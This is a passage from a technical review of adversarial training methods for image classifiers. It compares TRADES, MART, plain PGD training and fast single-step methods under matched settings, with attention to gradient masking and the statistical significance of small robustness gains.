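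MAIL was designed to fix GAIRAT's reliance on counting PGD steps, which Wang, Liu and colleagues considered unreliable. They gave the example of an image on which PGD stopped making progress after 14 steps. GAIRAT would treat that image as safe, although an improved attack fooled the model at the 15th step. MAIL replaces the count with the gap between class probabilities. Under AutoAttack, the cross-entropy version of MAIL was about 11 points more accurate than GAIRAT. It was still 0.7 points less accurate than plain PGD training, and 1.4 points less accurate on a WRN-32-10, so the unreliable count was only part of GAIRAT's problem.

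Reweighting worked better with TRADES. The TRADES version of MAIL reweights only the KL penalty, so easy images still count in full in the cross-entropy term on clean images. It beat ordinary TRADES under AutoAttack by 2.5 points on the ResNet-18 and by 0.5 on the WRN-32-10. Its clean accuracy was more than 2 points lower on both networks, so part of the gain may come from the usual tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy.

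### Stopping the training attack early

Friendly adversarial training stops the attack on a training image soon after the model misclassifies it, instead of running all ten steps. The number of steps allowed after misclassification increases during training. Pang and colleagues tested three schedules for that increase on a ResNet-18, with all other settings the same as for plain PGD training.

| Epochs at which the attack gains a step | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
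|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack throughout | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
| 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

The method raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowers robust accuracy by less than one point when measured with PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. The gain in clean accuracy may still justify that larger loss for some uses.

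Wang, Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 runs don't show the same pattern. Friendly adversarial training was 2.1 points below plain PGD training under PGD-100 but only 1.0 below under AutoAttack. The two studies used different training settings and different versions of PGD, so the other study's extra loss under AutoAttack may depend on either. In both studies, stopping the attack early raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

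### When TRADES itself masks gradients

The published TRADES model's reported robustness holds up under AutoAttack, but that of some other TRADES runs doesn't. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks that differed only in random seed. Two of their CIFAR-100 runs with β = 3 gave the following results.

| Run | Clean | PGD-10 | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
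|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

A researcher who chose between these runs by clean and PGD-10 accuracy would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust as the other. Square Attack normally causes fewer errors than a gradient attack because it uses less information about the model, so its success here is strong evidence of gradient masking.

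Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least 8 points above its accuracy under Square Attack. They trained ten CIFAR-100 networks at each setting.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Unstable at β = 1 | Unstable at β = 3 | Unstable at β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.01 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 128 | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 128 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
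| 256 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At the usual β of 6, only 2 of 50 runs failed. Failure was more common with smaller β, smaller batches, higher learning rates and, at least at low β, more classes. With a batch size of 256 and β = 1, one of six runs failed on CIFAR-10, compared with all ten on CIFAR-100. None of the 12 CIFAR-10 runs at β = 3 or β = 6 failed, but six runs at each value are too few to rule out an occasional failure. If one run in ten failed, all six would succeed about half the time.

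The learning rate in these CIFAR-100 runs never dropped, which is unusual and probably made failure more likely. When Li and colleagues divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150, all three runs at β = 1 still failed, with an average accuracy of 28.80% under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack. None of the three runs at β = 3 failed. If the true failure rate at β = 3 were still 7 in 10, the chance of three successes would be about 3%.

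To find the cause, Li and colleagues tracked one unstable run through training. They measured how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation limit if the gradient at the attack's final point were reliable. This quantity is zero when the attack has fully converged, and it rose sharply from epoch 102. During that epoch, the gradient of the KL penalty with respect to the weights spiked on several batches, while the gradient of the clean cross-entropy stayed relatively steady. In some epochs, the network classified the attacked training images more accurately than the clean ones.

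They conclude that the network overfits to the TRADES training attack. The attack increases the difference between two of the model's own predictions, training reduces it, and the penalty contains no fixed label. Part of the odd accuracy result may have a simpler explanation, since an attack that maximises KL divergence can push a misclassified image towards the correct class, and a CIFAR-100 network misclassifies many images. This wouldn't explain why the change was so sudden, though. It is also unclear why a smaller β should make things worse if the penalty is responsible. One guess is that a weak penalty encourages masking but isn't strong enough to make predictions stable.

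Some unstable runs recovered on their own after one large weight update. Li and colleagues imitated this by adding random noise to the images in ten batches whenever their convergence measure passed a threshold. On the seeds that had failed, average AutoAttack accuracy rose from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as for regular runs. They advise against fully trusting TRADES as a baseline without such a fix. At β = 6 that advice seems too strong, because failures are rare and running AutoAttack on the finished model reveals them.

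### How far AutoAttack can be trusted

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. It failed to lower the reported robust accuracy of only one model, which the original researchers had tested using a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Their figure was 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack's.

For ordinary adversarially trained networks, a larger attack budget seems to change little. Robust accuracy for Rice and colleagues' model was 53.42% under AutoAttack and 53.38% under Gowal and colleagues' suite, which uses more restarts and steps. For a model trained with extra data, the figures were 59.53% and 59.47%. These differences are far too small to explain TRADES's lead of 1 to 2 points over plain PGD training in Pang and colleagues' matched runs on wide networks.

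AutoAttack is less reliable for models that mask their gradients thoroughly. Only one of its four attacks, Square Attack, needs no gradient, and it is much weaker than the full ensemble on models that don't mask their gradients. The published TRADES model had 59.43% accuracy under Square Attack alone, but its true robust accuracy was at most 53.08%. If the other three attacks failed on a model, its AutoAttack score could be several points too high, and researchers would have to design an attack for that model to find out.

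## What gain is left when settings, stopping and attack are all matched?

TRADES beats plain PGD training on CIFAR-10 by about one percentage point in accuracy under attack when both use the same network, schedule, stopping rule and strong test attack. Its clean accuracy is about two points lower. MART has a similar lead in one of two matched tests and none in the other. These figures come from Gowal and colleagues, who trained more than 150 robust models in 2020 to find out which parts of the training recipe matter.

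### The matched comparison

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with each loss. Every run used a weight decay of 5×10⁻⁴, a ten-step training attack and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which they divided by ten halfway and three-quarters of the way through. Runs on CIFAR-10 alone lasted 200 epochs with a batch size of 128. They then repeated the comparison with 500,000 added unlabelled photographs from the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset, which a separate classifier labelled. Those runs used batches of 1,024, half from each dataset.

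Gowal and colleagues used the same stopping rule for all three losses. Throughout training, they measured accuracy on 1,024 held-out images under a 40-step PGD attack, and they kept the checkpoint that scored highest. They then attacked all 10,000 test images with their combination of AutoAttack's two gradient attacks and MultiTargeted.

| Loss | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
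|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training (average of ten runs) | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| TRADES | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
| MART | 80.51% | 51.93% | 90.45% | 58.25% |

TRADES beats plain PGD training by 1.11 points in robust accuracy without extra images and by 1.04 with them. MART beats it by 1.13 points without extra images, but MART's clean accuracy is 4.3 points lower. With extra images, MART is slightly worse than plain PGD training in both robust and clean accuracy.

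The baseline doesn't seem unusually weak. With a WRN-34-20, Gowal and colleagues' plain PGD training reached 52.91%, compared with 53.38% for Rice and colleagues' released model under the same attacks. Their TRADES model trained with extra images reached 59.45%, almost identical to the 59.47% of another group's earlier TRADES model, which used the same extra images.

The shared settings may still have suited some losses better than others. Gowal and colleagues note that the best learning-rate schedule could differ between plain PGD training and TRADES, and theirs came from years of work on plain PGD training. On the other hand, raising the batch size to 512 brought plain PGD training to 51.68%, only 0.2 points below TRADES at 128. They don't report TRADES at 512 without their other improvements, so we can't tell whether TRADES would have gained as much. MART may also have been at a disadvantage,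 because its checkpoints were selected using a PGD attack and MART tends to mask gradients from such attacks.

### Is one point more than noise?

A one-point lead could come from lucky training runs, how the researchers picked their models, or the particular images in the test set.

Gowal and colleagues trained the plain PGD baseline ten times, and its robust accuracy varied by 0.23 points without extra images and 0.25 with them (presumably standard deviations). For TRADES and MART they trained two models each and tested the one that did better on the held-out images. The table therefore compares an average with the better of two, which favours the variants. If the robust accuracies of two runs, *a*₁ and *a*₂, are draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the better one has an expected accuracy of

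$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a_1,a_2)\big] = \mu + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx \mu + 0.56\,\sigma$$

With σ = 0.23, picking the better run adds at most 0.13 points on average, and only if the researchers always picked the run with the higher test accuracy. They picked using 1,024 held-out images. If two models disagree on a tenth of those images, the measured gap between them has a standard error of about one point. Real differences between runs are much smaller, so the choice was close to random and probably added only a few hundredths of a point.

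Subtracting the full 0.13 points still leaves TRADES with a lead of 0.98 points. If TRADES varies between runs as much as plain PGD training does, that lead is about four times the standard error of the difference between one TRADES run and the average of ten plain runs, which is about 0.24 points. With extra images, the same calculation gives a lead of 0.90 points and a standard error of 0.26. The assumption about TRADES seems safe, since Pang and colleagues measured a standard deviation of only 0.10 points over five TRADES runs. Lucky training runs are therefore unlikely to explain the lead.

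The test set is a separate source of uncertainty, because its 10,000 images are only a sample of the photographs a classifier might face. An accuracy near 51% has a standard error of 0.5 points. If researchers tested two models on different sets of 10,000 images, the difference in accuracy would have a standard error of 0.71 points. The gap would have to be at least about 1.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, and the lead of TRADES is smaller than that.

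But all these models faced the same images, so an image that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, can't contribute to the difference. Only images on which exactly one of the two models is right matter. If *d* is the share of such images, Δ the difference in accuracy and *n* the number of test images, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

| Comparison on 10,000 images | Standard error | Smallest clear difference (95%) |
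|---|---|---|
| Different images for each model | 0.71 | 1.4 points |
| Same images, models disagree on 30% | 0.55 | 1.1 points |
| Same images, models disagree on 20% | 0.45 | 0.9 points |
| Same images, models disagree on 10% | 0.32 | 0.6 points |

Gowal and colleagues report overall accuracies but not *d*, which can be roughly estimated from the variation between their ten baseline runs. If each image's outcome varies independently from run to run, two runs disagree on a share 2*n*σ² of the images, which is 11% for σ = 0.23 points (0.0023 as a fraction). Two models trained with different losses presumably disagree more often, but they would have to disagree on about 32% of images before a lead of 1.11 points stopped being clear. The lead is therefore probably real for images like these as well.

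Smaller gaps in the table mean little. MART's 51.93% and TRADES's 51.91% differ by two images out of 10,000. MART's 0.16-point deficit with extra images is also well within the noise.

Pang and colleagues' matched runs also support a small lead for TRADES, of 0.5 to 1.6 points depending on the network.

### Separating the attack from the training loss

TRADES changes both the training loss and the objective of the training attack. To separate the two, Gowal and colleagues trained models with every combination of two training losses and three attack objectives: cross-entropy, KL divergence and a margin loss (the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score).

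| Training loss | Attack maximises | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | cross-entropy | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain | KL | 88.21% | 48.53% | 91.86% | 56.89% |
| Plain | margin | 85.12% | 48.79% | 90.01% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | cross-entropy | 83.01% | 52.76% | 89.12% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
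| TRADES | margin | 81.60% | 51.28% | 86.88% | 57.82% |

TRADES gives higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training for every attack objective, with and without extra images. The advantage ranges from 0.6 points, when both use cross-entropy attacks and extra images, to 3.4 points.

Without extra images, the KL attack hurts TRADES. Going from plain PGD training to the TRADES loss with a cross-entropy attack adds 1.96 points, but switching to the KL attack removes 0.85, which leaves the original lead of 1.11. With extra images, the loss change adds 0.57 points and the KL attack adds another 0.47. The 0.47 gain is less than twice its standard error, so the KL attack may not help there.

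The TRADES loss with a cross-entropy attack has the largest lead without extra images, at 1.96 points, and slightly higher clean accuracy than ordinary TRADES. This lead is probably slightly overstated, because it comes from the best of three versions, which was identified as the best only from the test results.

Switching to a KL attack hurts the robustness of plain training more than that of TRADES. Plain training loses 2.3 points of robust accuracy and gains 3.4 points of clean accuracy. A KL attack can push misclassified images towards the right class, making them easier to train on, which would explain both changes. TRADES may be less affected because its loss penalises any difference between the predictions on the clean and attacked images, whichever way the attack has moved the image.

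*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) also used one training attack for both losses, a ten-step APGD on cross-entropy with a limit of 4/255. It covers the fine-tuning of 40 pretrained networks on six datasets, with both losses and three fine-tuning procedures, for a total of 1,440 configurations. The researchers tuned the training settings instead of using one set throughout. TRADES did better overall, and significantly better on networks with 80 to 90 million parameters. This is evidence that the training loss itself gives an advantage, but the size of that advantage under the usual threat model is unclear, because the study scores each network on clean images, three kinds of adversarial attack and common distortions such as blur, and because fine-tuning a pretrained network may behave differently from training a new one.

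### A better trade-off or another point on it?

Robust accuracy alone isn't enough to judge which loss is better, because researchers can usually raise it by giving up clean accuracy. In the matched comparison without extra images, TRADES gained 1.11 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.11 points of clean accuracy. It would therefore classify more images correctly overall only if an attacker altered more than about 66% of them, or more than 71% in the comparison with extra images. These thresholds are rough, particularly the first, because the baseline's clean accuracy varied by 1.2 points between runs.

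Plain PGD training can make a similar exchange without a new loss. Its training attack normally has the same limit as the test attack, 8/255, but the training limit can be larger. A larger limit forces the model to keep its decision boundary further from each image, so it should classify more test images correctly under a change of 8/255. Gowal and colleagues trained both losses with limits 10% and 20% larger and still tested every model at 8/255.

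| Loss | Training limit | Clean, CIFAR-10 only | Robust, CIFAR-10 only | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 8/255 | 84.85% | 50.80% | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| Plain PGD training | 8.8/255 | 82.13% | 51.65% | 90.16% | 58.72% |
| Plain PGD training | 9.6/255 | 83.60% | 51.81% | 89.39% | 58.77% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 82.74% | 51.91% | 88.36% | 59.45% |
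| TRADES | 8.8/255 | 82.93% | 52.80% | 86.86% | 59.21% |
| TRADES | 9.6/255 | 81.85% | 52.50% | 85.79% | 58.64% |

Without extra training images, plain PGD training at 9.6/255 is 0.1 points less robust than ordinary TRADES, but its clean accuracy is 0.9 points higher. Based on these two models, TRADES doesn't improve the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

However, TRADES also gains from a larger training limit. At 8.8/255 its robust accuracy rises by 0.9 points, about as much as plain PGD training gains from the same change, and its clean accuracy doesn't fall. Gowal and colleagues write in their main text that TRADES does not get similar improvements from larger limits, but the results in their appendix contradict this for training without extra images.

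If each loss uses the best of its three limits, TRADES leads by 1.0 point in robust accuracy (52.80% to 51.81%), but its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. The TRADES loss with a cross-entropy attack gives nearly the same result, 52.76% robust and 83.01% clean. The two plain PGD models trained with larger limits differ by 1.5 points in clean accuracy but by less than 0.2 in robust accuracy, so giving up another half point of clean accuracy probably wouldn't close the gap. TRADES seems to offer a slightly better trade-off here, although each of these figures comes from a single selected model.

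With extra images, a larger training limit helps plain PGD training less. Its best robust accuracy is 58.77%, 0.7 points below the 59.45% of ordinary TRADES, though its clean accuracy is then 1.0 point higher. Going from 8.8/255 to 9.6/255 lowered its clean accuracy by 0.8 points and barely raised its robust accuracy, so plain PGD training probably can't match the robustness of TRADES by raising the limit further. At higher clean accuracy, the two are hard to tell apart. TRADES with a cross-entropy attack has 58.98% robust and 89.12% clean accuracy, while plain PGD training at 9.6/255 has 58.77% and 89.39%.

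MART looks worse when clean accuracy is also considered. Without extra images, plain PGD training with a perturbation limit of 9.6/255 has about the same robust accuracy as MART and 3.1 points more clean accuracy. With extra images, plain PGD training at the normal limit scores higher than MART on both measures, though its advantage in robust accuracy is unclear. Gowal and colleagues report only one MART penalty weight per dataset, and another value might do better.

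### Why losses should be compared as curves

TRADES reaches a different clean and robust accuracy at each value of β, and plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy for many values gives a curve. Researchers can trace a curve for plain PGD training by changing the training limit. A loss improves the trade-off if its curve lies above the other, meaning it has higher robust accuracy at the same clean accuracy. Comparing one point from each curve can't show this unless one model is better on both measures.

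*SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different way to train robust networks, but it also reports results for TRADES and MART at different penalty weights. The experiments used a ResNet-10 without batch normalisation, a smaller network than the others in these comparisons, and tested it with PGD-20 on CIFAR-10. The table shows six of the ten weights tried.

| Penalty weight | TRADES, clean | TRADES, PGD-20 | MART, clean | MART, PGD-20 |
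|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.64% | 16.52% | 80.82% | 43.39% |
| 1 | 83.69% | 35.27% | 80.30% | 44.10% |
| 3 | 80.20% | 42.53% | 78.25% | 45.32% |
| 5 | 78.39% | 44.40% | 76.84% | 46.00% |
| 9 | 75.61% | 45.38% | 75.88% | 46.60% |
| 15 | 72.80% | 44.80% | 72.78% | 46.41% |

The two curves start in different places because the losses reduce to different methods as the weight approaches zero. TRADES becomes ordinary training on clean images, which gives almost no robustness. MART becomes training on attacked images with its boosted cross-entropy, so its first row is close to plain PGD training, which had 80.64% clean accuracy and 42.86% accuracy under PGD-20 on the same network. Raising the weight from 9 to 15 lowers clean and robust accuracy for both losses.

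Ma and colleagues selected the weight with the highest PGD-20 accuracy, which was 9 for both losses. At that weight, TRADES leads plain PGD training by 2.5 points, but its clean accuracy is 5.0 points lower. The lead disappears when the clean accuracies are similar. With β = 3, TRADES is slightly behind plain PGD training on both measures. Linear interpolation between the results for β = 1 and β = 3 gives TRADES a robust accuracy of about 41.6% at the same clean accuracy as plain PGD training, which is roughly one point below plain PGD training's robust accuracy. The true curve probably lies above the straight line, which would make the gap a little smaller.

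The training schedules weren't matched, though. Plain PGD training ran for 200 epochs, and Ma and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-20 accuracy. TRADES and MART followed the 120-epoch schedule in MART's public code. The difference may have favoured plain PGD training, so these results don't show that TRADES has the worse curve. Even so, they show that a 2.5-point lead at one value of β is compatible with no lead at equal clean accuracy.

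The choice of attack also affects comparisons between curves. Under PGD-20, the MART curve is about one point above plain PGD training at the same clean accuracy. Ma and colleagues also ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately on their selected models. Under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, MART with a weight of 9 led plain PGD training by 3.4 points. Under targeted APGD with the DLR loss, it led by only 0.2 points (39.22% to 38.99%), and its clean accuracy was 4.8 points lower. TRADES still led plain PGD training by 1.3 points under that attack. MART's advantage in the table could therefore disappear if someone retraced the curves with AutoAttack.

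Later work still tends to report TRADES at a single value of β. *SORA* (2026), a paper on adversarial training with less compute, sets β to 6 in all its experiments, following Zhang and colleagues' recommendation for CIFAR-10. A standard value makes results easier to compare between papers, but a new method may then beat TRADES on one measure only because it sits at a different point on the trade-off.

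*MemLoss* (2025), which proposes reusing adversarial examples during training, comes closer to a proper comparison. It plots clean and robust accuracy for TRADES with β between 1.5 and 4, for TRADES combined with the new method, and for plain adversarial training. The combination has higher robust accuracy than TRADES at similar clean accuracy. On a ResNet-18 with a perturbation limit of 12/255, adding the new method to TRADES raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 32.77% to 33.10%, but raised clean accuracy by 3.0 points, so a comparison of robust accuracy alone would miss the larger gain.

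The literature seems to lack curves for TRADES and plain PGD training under AutoAttack with all other settings matched and several seeds per point. The nearest substitute is Gowal and colleagues' results at three training limits per loss, which cover only a short stretch of each curve. The full experiment would not need an unusual amount of compute by current standards. Gowal and colleagues trained one WRN-28-10 without extra data in about an hour and a half on 32 cores of Google's TPU chips, so 30 runs (two losses, five settings of each, three seeds per setting) would take about 45 hours on the same hardware.

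### The disagreement with Rice and colleagues

Gowal and colleagues say their result contradicts Rice and colleagues, who concluded that plain PGD training with early stopping is as robust as the best newer methods. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, plain PGD training beat their rerun of TRADES by 1.8 points, but in Gowal and colleagues' experiments it lost to TRADES by 1.1 points. Both papers used early stopping for both losses, so the stopping rule can't explain the difference.

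Most of the disagreement comes from unmatched settings. In Rice and colleagues' comparison, only plain PGD training had the higher weight decay. Pang and colleagues reproduced the ranking with those settings, but TRADES moved ahead of plain PGD training once both had the same weight decay. On wide networks, TRADES compared better with plain PGD training under AutoAttack than under PGD-10, so Rice and colleagues' weaker attack may also have understated its advantage.

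One of Gowal and colleagues' results fits this explanation poorly. They trained plain PGD models with several values of weight decay and measured 50.72% robust accuracy at 1×10⁻⁴, almost the same as the 50.80% at 5×10⁻⁴. Pang and colleagues had lost 5.8 points from the same reduction on a WRN-34-10. Both groups first lowered the learning rate at epoch 100 and kept the best checkpoint, but they used different networks and software. The effect of weight decay evidently depends on details that neither paper isolates. Pang and colleagues' experiments are still the better guide to Rice and colleagues' comparison, because they used a base recipe from that group and reproduced the same ranking.

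The papers also address different questions, so their findings are compatible. Rice and colleagues asked whether plain PGD training could match the robustness reported for newer methods, and it could. TRADES had first appeared to lead by 9.6 points, but under matched settings it leads by only one to two. Gowal and colleagues asked which loss gives the more robust model when everything else is equal, and on CIFAR-10 that is TRADES.

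If Rice and colleagues' conclusion means that the losses are equally good, the matched results at the normal training limit still contradict it for robust accuracy. TRADES has slightly higher robust accuracy there, but lower clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues' results with larger limits suggest that TRADES keeps about a point of its advantage when both losses can adjust the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but this is based on a handful of models from one research group.

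## Do newer methods beat plain PGD training in controlled comparisons?

Newer methods mostly don't beat plain PGD training in controlled comparisons. In a large controlled comparison from 2026, none of 19 training methods that use less compute was more robust on CIFAR-10 than plain PGD training with weight averaging, although 15 of them beat plain PGD training without it. Another newer method reportedly beat plain PGD training by almost 12 points, but it scored 17 points lower than plain PGD training under an attack later designed for that method. For other recent losses, such as decoupled KL, no outside group seems to have published a matched comparison.

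### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark covers methods that replace the many attack steps of PGD training with a procedure that takes less compute, usually a single step. Single-step training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, an abrupt collapse in robustness, and several of the methods add a loss term to prevent it. GradAlign penalises differences in gradient direction between neighbouring points, ELLE penalises nonlinear changes in the loss near each image, and NuAT penalises inconsistent predictions around each image. Other methods change the attack's starting point instead of the loss. FGSM-PGI, for example, sets the starting point using gradient information saved earlier in training.

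Pan and Yao reimplemented every method in one codebase. They tested the methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. For Tiny-ImageNet, they replaced the ResNet-18 with the closely related PreActResNet-18. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
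| Plain PGD training | 85.35% | 46.31% | 44.33% | 6,954 s |
| Plain PGD training, weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17% | 50.49% | 7,027 s |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 54.63% | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| LIET | 80.68% | 55.97% | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 55.82% | 49.89% | 2,647 s |
| GAT | 85.10% | 53.81% | 49.15% | 2,876 s |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.54% | 53.12% | 48.64% | 1,824 s |

NuAT takes 42% as long as averaged PGD training and comes within 0.4 points of it. The gap is almost three times its standard error over the three seeds, so it is probably real, but many users would accept it to save that much time.

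The choice of attack again changes the ranking. LIET leads averaged PGD training by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

GAT is harder to rank because on CIFAR-10 its robust accuracy is 1.3 points lower than that of averaged PGD training, but its clean accuracy is 2.7 points higher. It would classify more images correctly overall unless an attacker altered more than about two thirds of them, so it may be a useful alternative on that dataset. Its robust accuracy is 4.8 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.4 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet, though it keeps a large lead in clean accuracy on both.

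### Which row is the baseline?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can "match or surpass PGD-AT robustness" with much less compute. Whether they surpass it depends on which of the two PGD rows is the baseline. The next table shows how many of the methods that use less compute score above each row under AutoAttack.

| Dataset | Plain PGD | Plain PGD, averaged | Best cheaper method | Methods above plain PGD | Methods above averaged PGD |
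|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.33% | 50.49% | NuAT, 50.10% | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.44% | 26.90% | LIET, 26.64% | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.04% | 19.77% | LIET, 19.88% | 11 of 18 | 1 of 18 |

The single exception is LIET's lead of 0.11 points on Tiny-ImageNet, which is about one standard error. LIET trained much faster than averaged PGD training, taking 2,344 seconds instead of 7,015 on CIFAR-100 and 11,463 instead of 28,573 on Tiny-ImageNet. GradAlign, another method described as fast, took 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD training, and scored 17.87%.

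The PGD row with weight averaging is the fair baseline, because Pan and Yao say they used weight averaging for every method. Their memory measurements suggest that the other PGD row was trained without it. That row used about 0.09 GB less memory than the averaged row on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, even though Tiny-ImageNet has larger images and training on it takes more than three times as much memory. Storing extra copies of the network's weights for averaging would explain a fixed difference, since the network's size barely depends on image size.

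The benchmark's design allows for such an exception. On the project page, Pan and Yao show each run loading a shared configuration file and a second file for the individual method. The second file could switch off averaging or label smoothing for one method, although they say they applied both to every method. If the plain PGD row lacked both, averaging would not account for all of the 6.2-point difference between the two rows.

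Pan and Yao's result without averaging is also weak compared with earlier work. Pang and colleagues' plain PGD training, without averaging or label smoothing, reached 48.51% under AutoAttack with a ResNet-18. Its robust accuracy was 4.2 points higher than Pan and Yao's, and its clean accuracy was 2.8 points lower. Robust overfitting produces higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy, the pattern in Pan and Yao's result. Choosing checkpoints on held-out images should have limited its effect, but Pan and Yao used a learning rate that rises and then falls, which Rice and colleagues had found to work worse than sudden drops.

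Weight averaging may have hidden this problem in the other row. After each update, the stored average becomes 99.95% of its old value plus 0.05% of the new weights, so it covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs at this batch size. This smooths out changes that a single checkpoint would include.

Pan and Yao report results both with and without averaging only for PGD training, so we can't tell whether averaging helps PGD training more than it helps the other methods.

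### Methods that fail on some runs or datasets

Repeated runs reveal failures that a single run could miss. Across three seeds on CIFAR-10, ELLE averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give about these figures. Average accuracy under PGD-50 was 47.19%, so testing with that attack alone might not have revealed the collapse.

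NuAT is the most robust of the lower-compute methods on CIFAR-10 and the least robust on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-100 it scored 23.04% under PGD-20 but 14.41% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy varied by 14.39 points between seeds. Pan and Yao used the same training settings for every method, so NuAT might do better on those two datasets with settings chosen for it.

Comparing N-FGSM with N-AAER comes close to isolating the effect of an added loss term. N-FGSM adds noise to the image before a single attack step, and N-AAER, judging by its name, adds the AAER penalty to N-FGSM. N-AAER did not achieve higher robust accuracy than N-FGSM on either dataset where Pan and Yao tested both.

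| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 53.22% | 24.86% |
| N-AAER | 77.67% | 47.38% | 51.95% | 22.74% |

It did make clean accuracy vary less between seeds. The standard deviation fell from 2.34 to 0.48 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.73 to 0.75 on CIFAR-100. That may be useful in a method meant to prevent collapses, but it is a different benefit from higher robustness.

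### LIET and other cheap methods

LIET, published in 2025, removes label information during training to prevent catastrophic overfitting. It had the highest AutoAttack score of the lower-compute methods on two of the three datasets. Pan and Yao are two of LIET's four authors, so their benchmark is not an independent test of it. But they reran the competing methods under shared settings instead of copying published figures, and LIET still did worse than averaged PGD training on both CIFAR datasets.

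The benchmark leaves out some recent methods, including TDAT, which Tong (2024) proposes in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*. TDAT aims to reduce the influence of misclassified images, the same group that MART singles out. Tong reports gains under PGD-10 of 1.59 points on CIFAR-10 and between 0.71 and 1.62 points on three other datasets. In Pan and Yao's results, LIET led averaged PGD training by 1.64 points under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10 but lost to it under AutoAttack. A gain of that size under PGD-10 is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness, although Tong also claims leading results under other attacks.

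No independent matched comparison seems to exist for TDAT, or for the 2026 method in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*.

### Dummy classes

In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), a different group from those behind MART and MAIL, propose a larger change to the training objective. Their method, DUCAT, gives each real class a "dummy" partner, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. Training steers clean images mainly towards the real class and attacked images mainly towards its dummy. At test time, the system replaces any predicted dummy class with its real partner, so an image's real class and its dummy both count as correct answers.

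Writing *y* for the correct class and *y*′ for its dummy partner, and using *p* and *q* for the clean and attacked probabilities as before, the loss on one image is

$$\ell = -\alpha\big[\beta_1\log p_y + (1-\beta_1)\log p_{y'}\big] - (1-\alpha)\big[\beta_2\log q_{y'} + (1-\beta_2)\log q_y\big]$$

Here α balances clean and attacked images, and β₁ and β₂ set how much of each label goes to the preferred class. Splitting the labels matters because when Wang and colleagues assigned clean images wholly to real classes and attacked images wholly to dummy classes, accuracy was very high under PGD-10 but collapsed under AutoAttack.

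To motivate the method, they trained ResNet-18 models with plain PGD training, TRADES, MART and Cons-AT, then attacked each model with PGD-10. On more than 80% of test images, either all four models resisted the attack or all four failed. Up to 40% of the attacked images fooled every model. They argue that requiring a network to put such images in their original class is too strict. The overlap doesn't establish this, because the images could be hard for reasons that a different label wouldn't fix.

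The overlap also suggests that the 1.11-point lead in Gowal and colleagues' matched comparison of plain PGD training and TRADES is clear. If all four models agree on more than 80% of images, these two methods must disagree on less than 20%. By the earlier calculation, the lead would be clear unless they disagreed on about 32% or more. This is only a rough check because the two studies used different networks and attacks.

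Wang and colleagues trained their own versions of the four baseline methods. They ran each three times and kept the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

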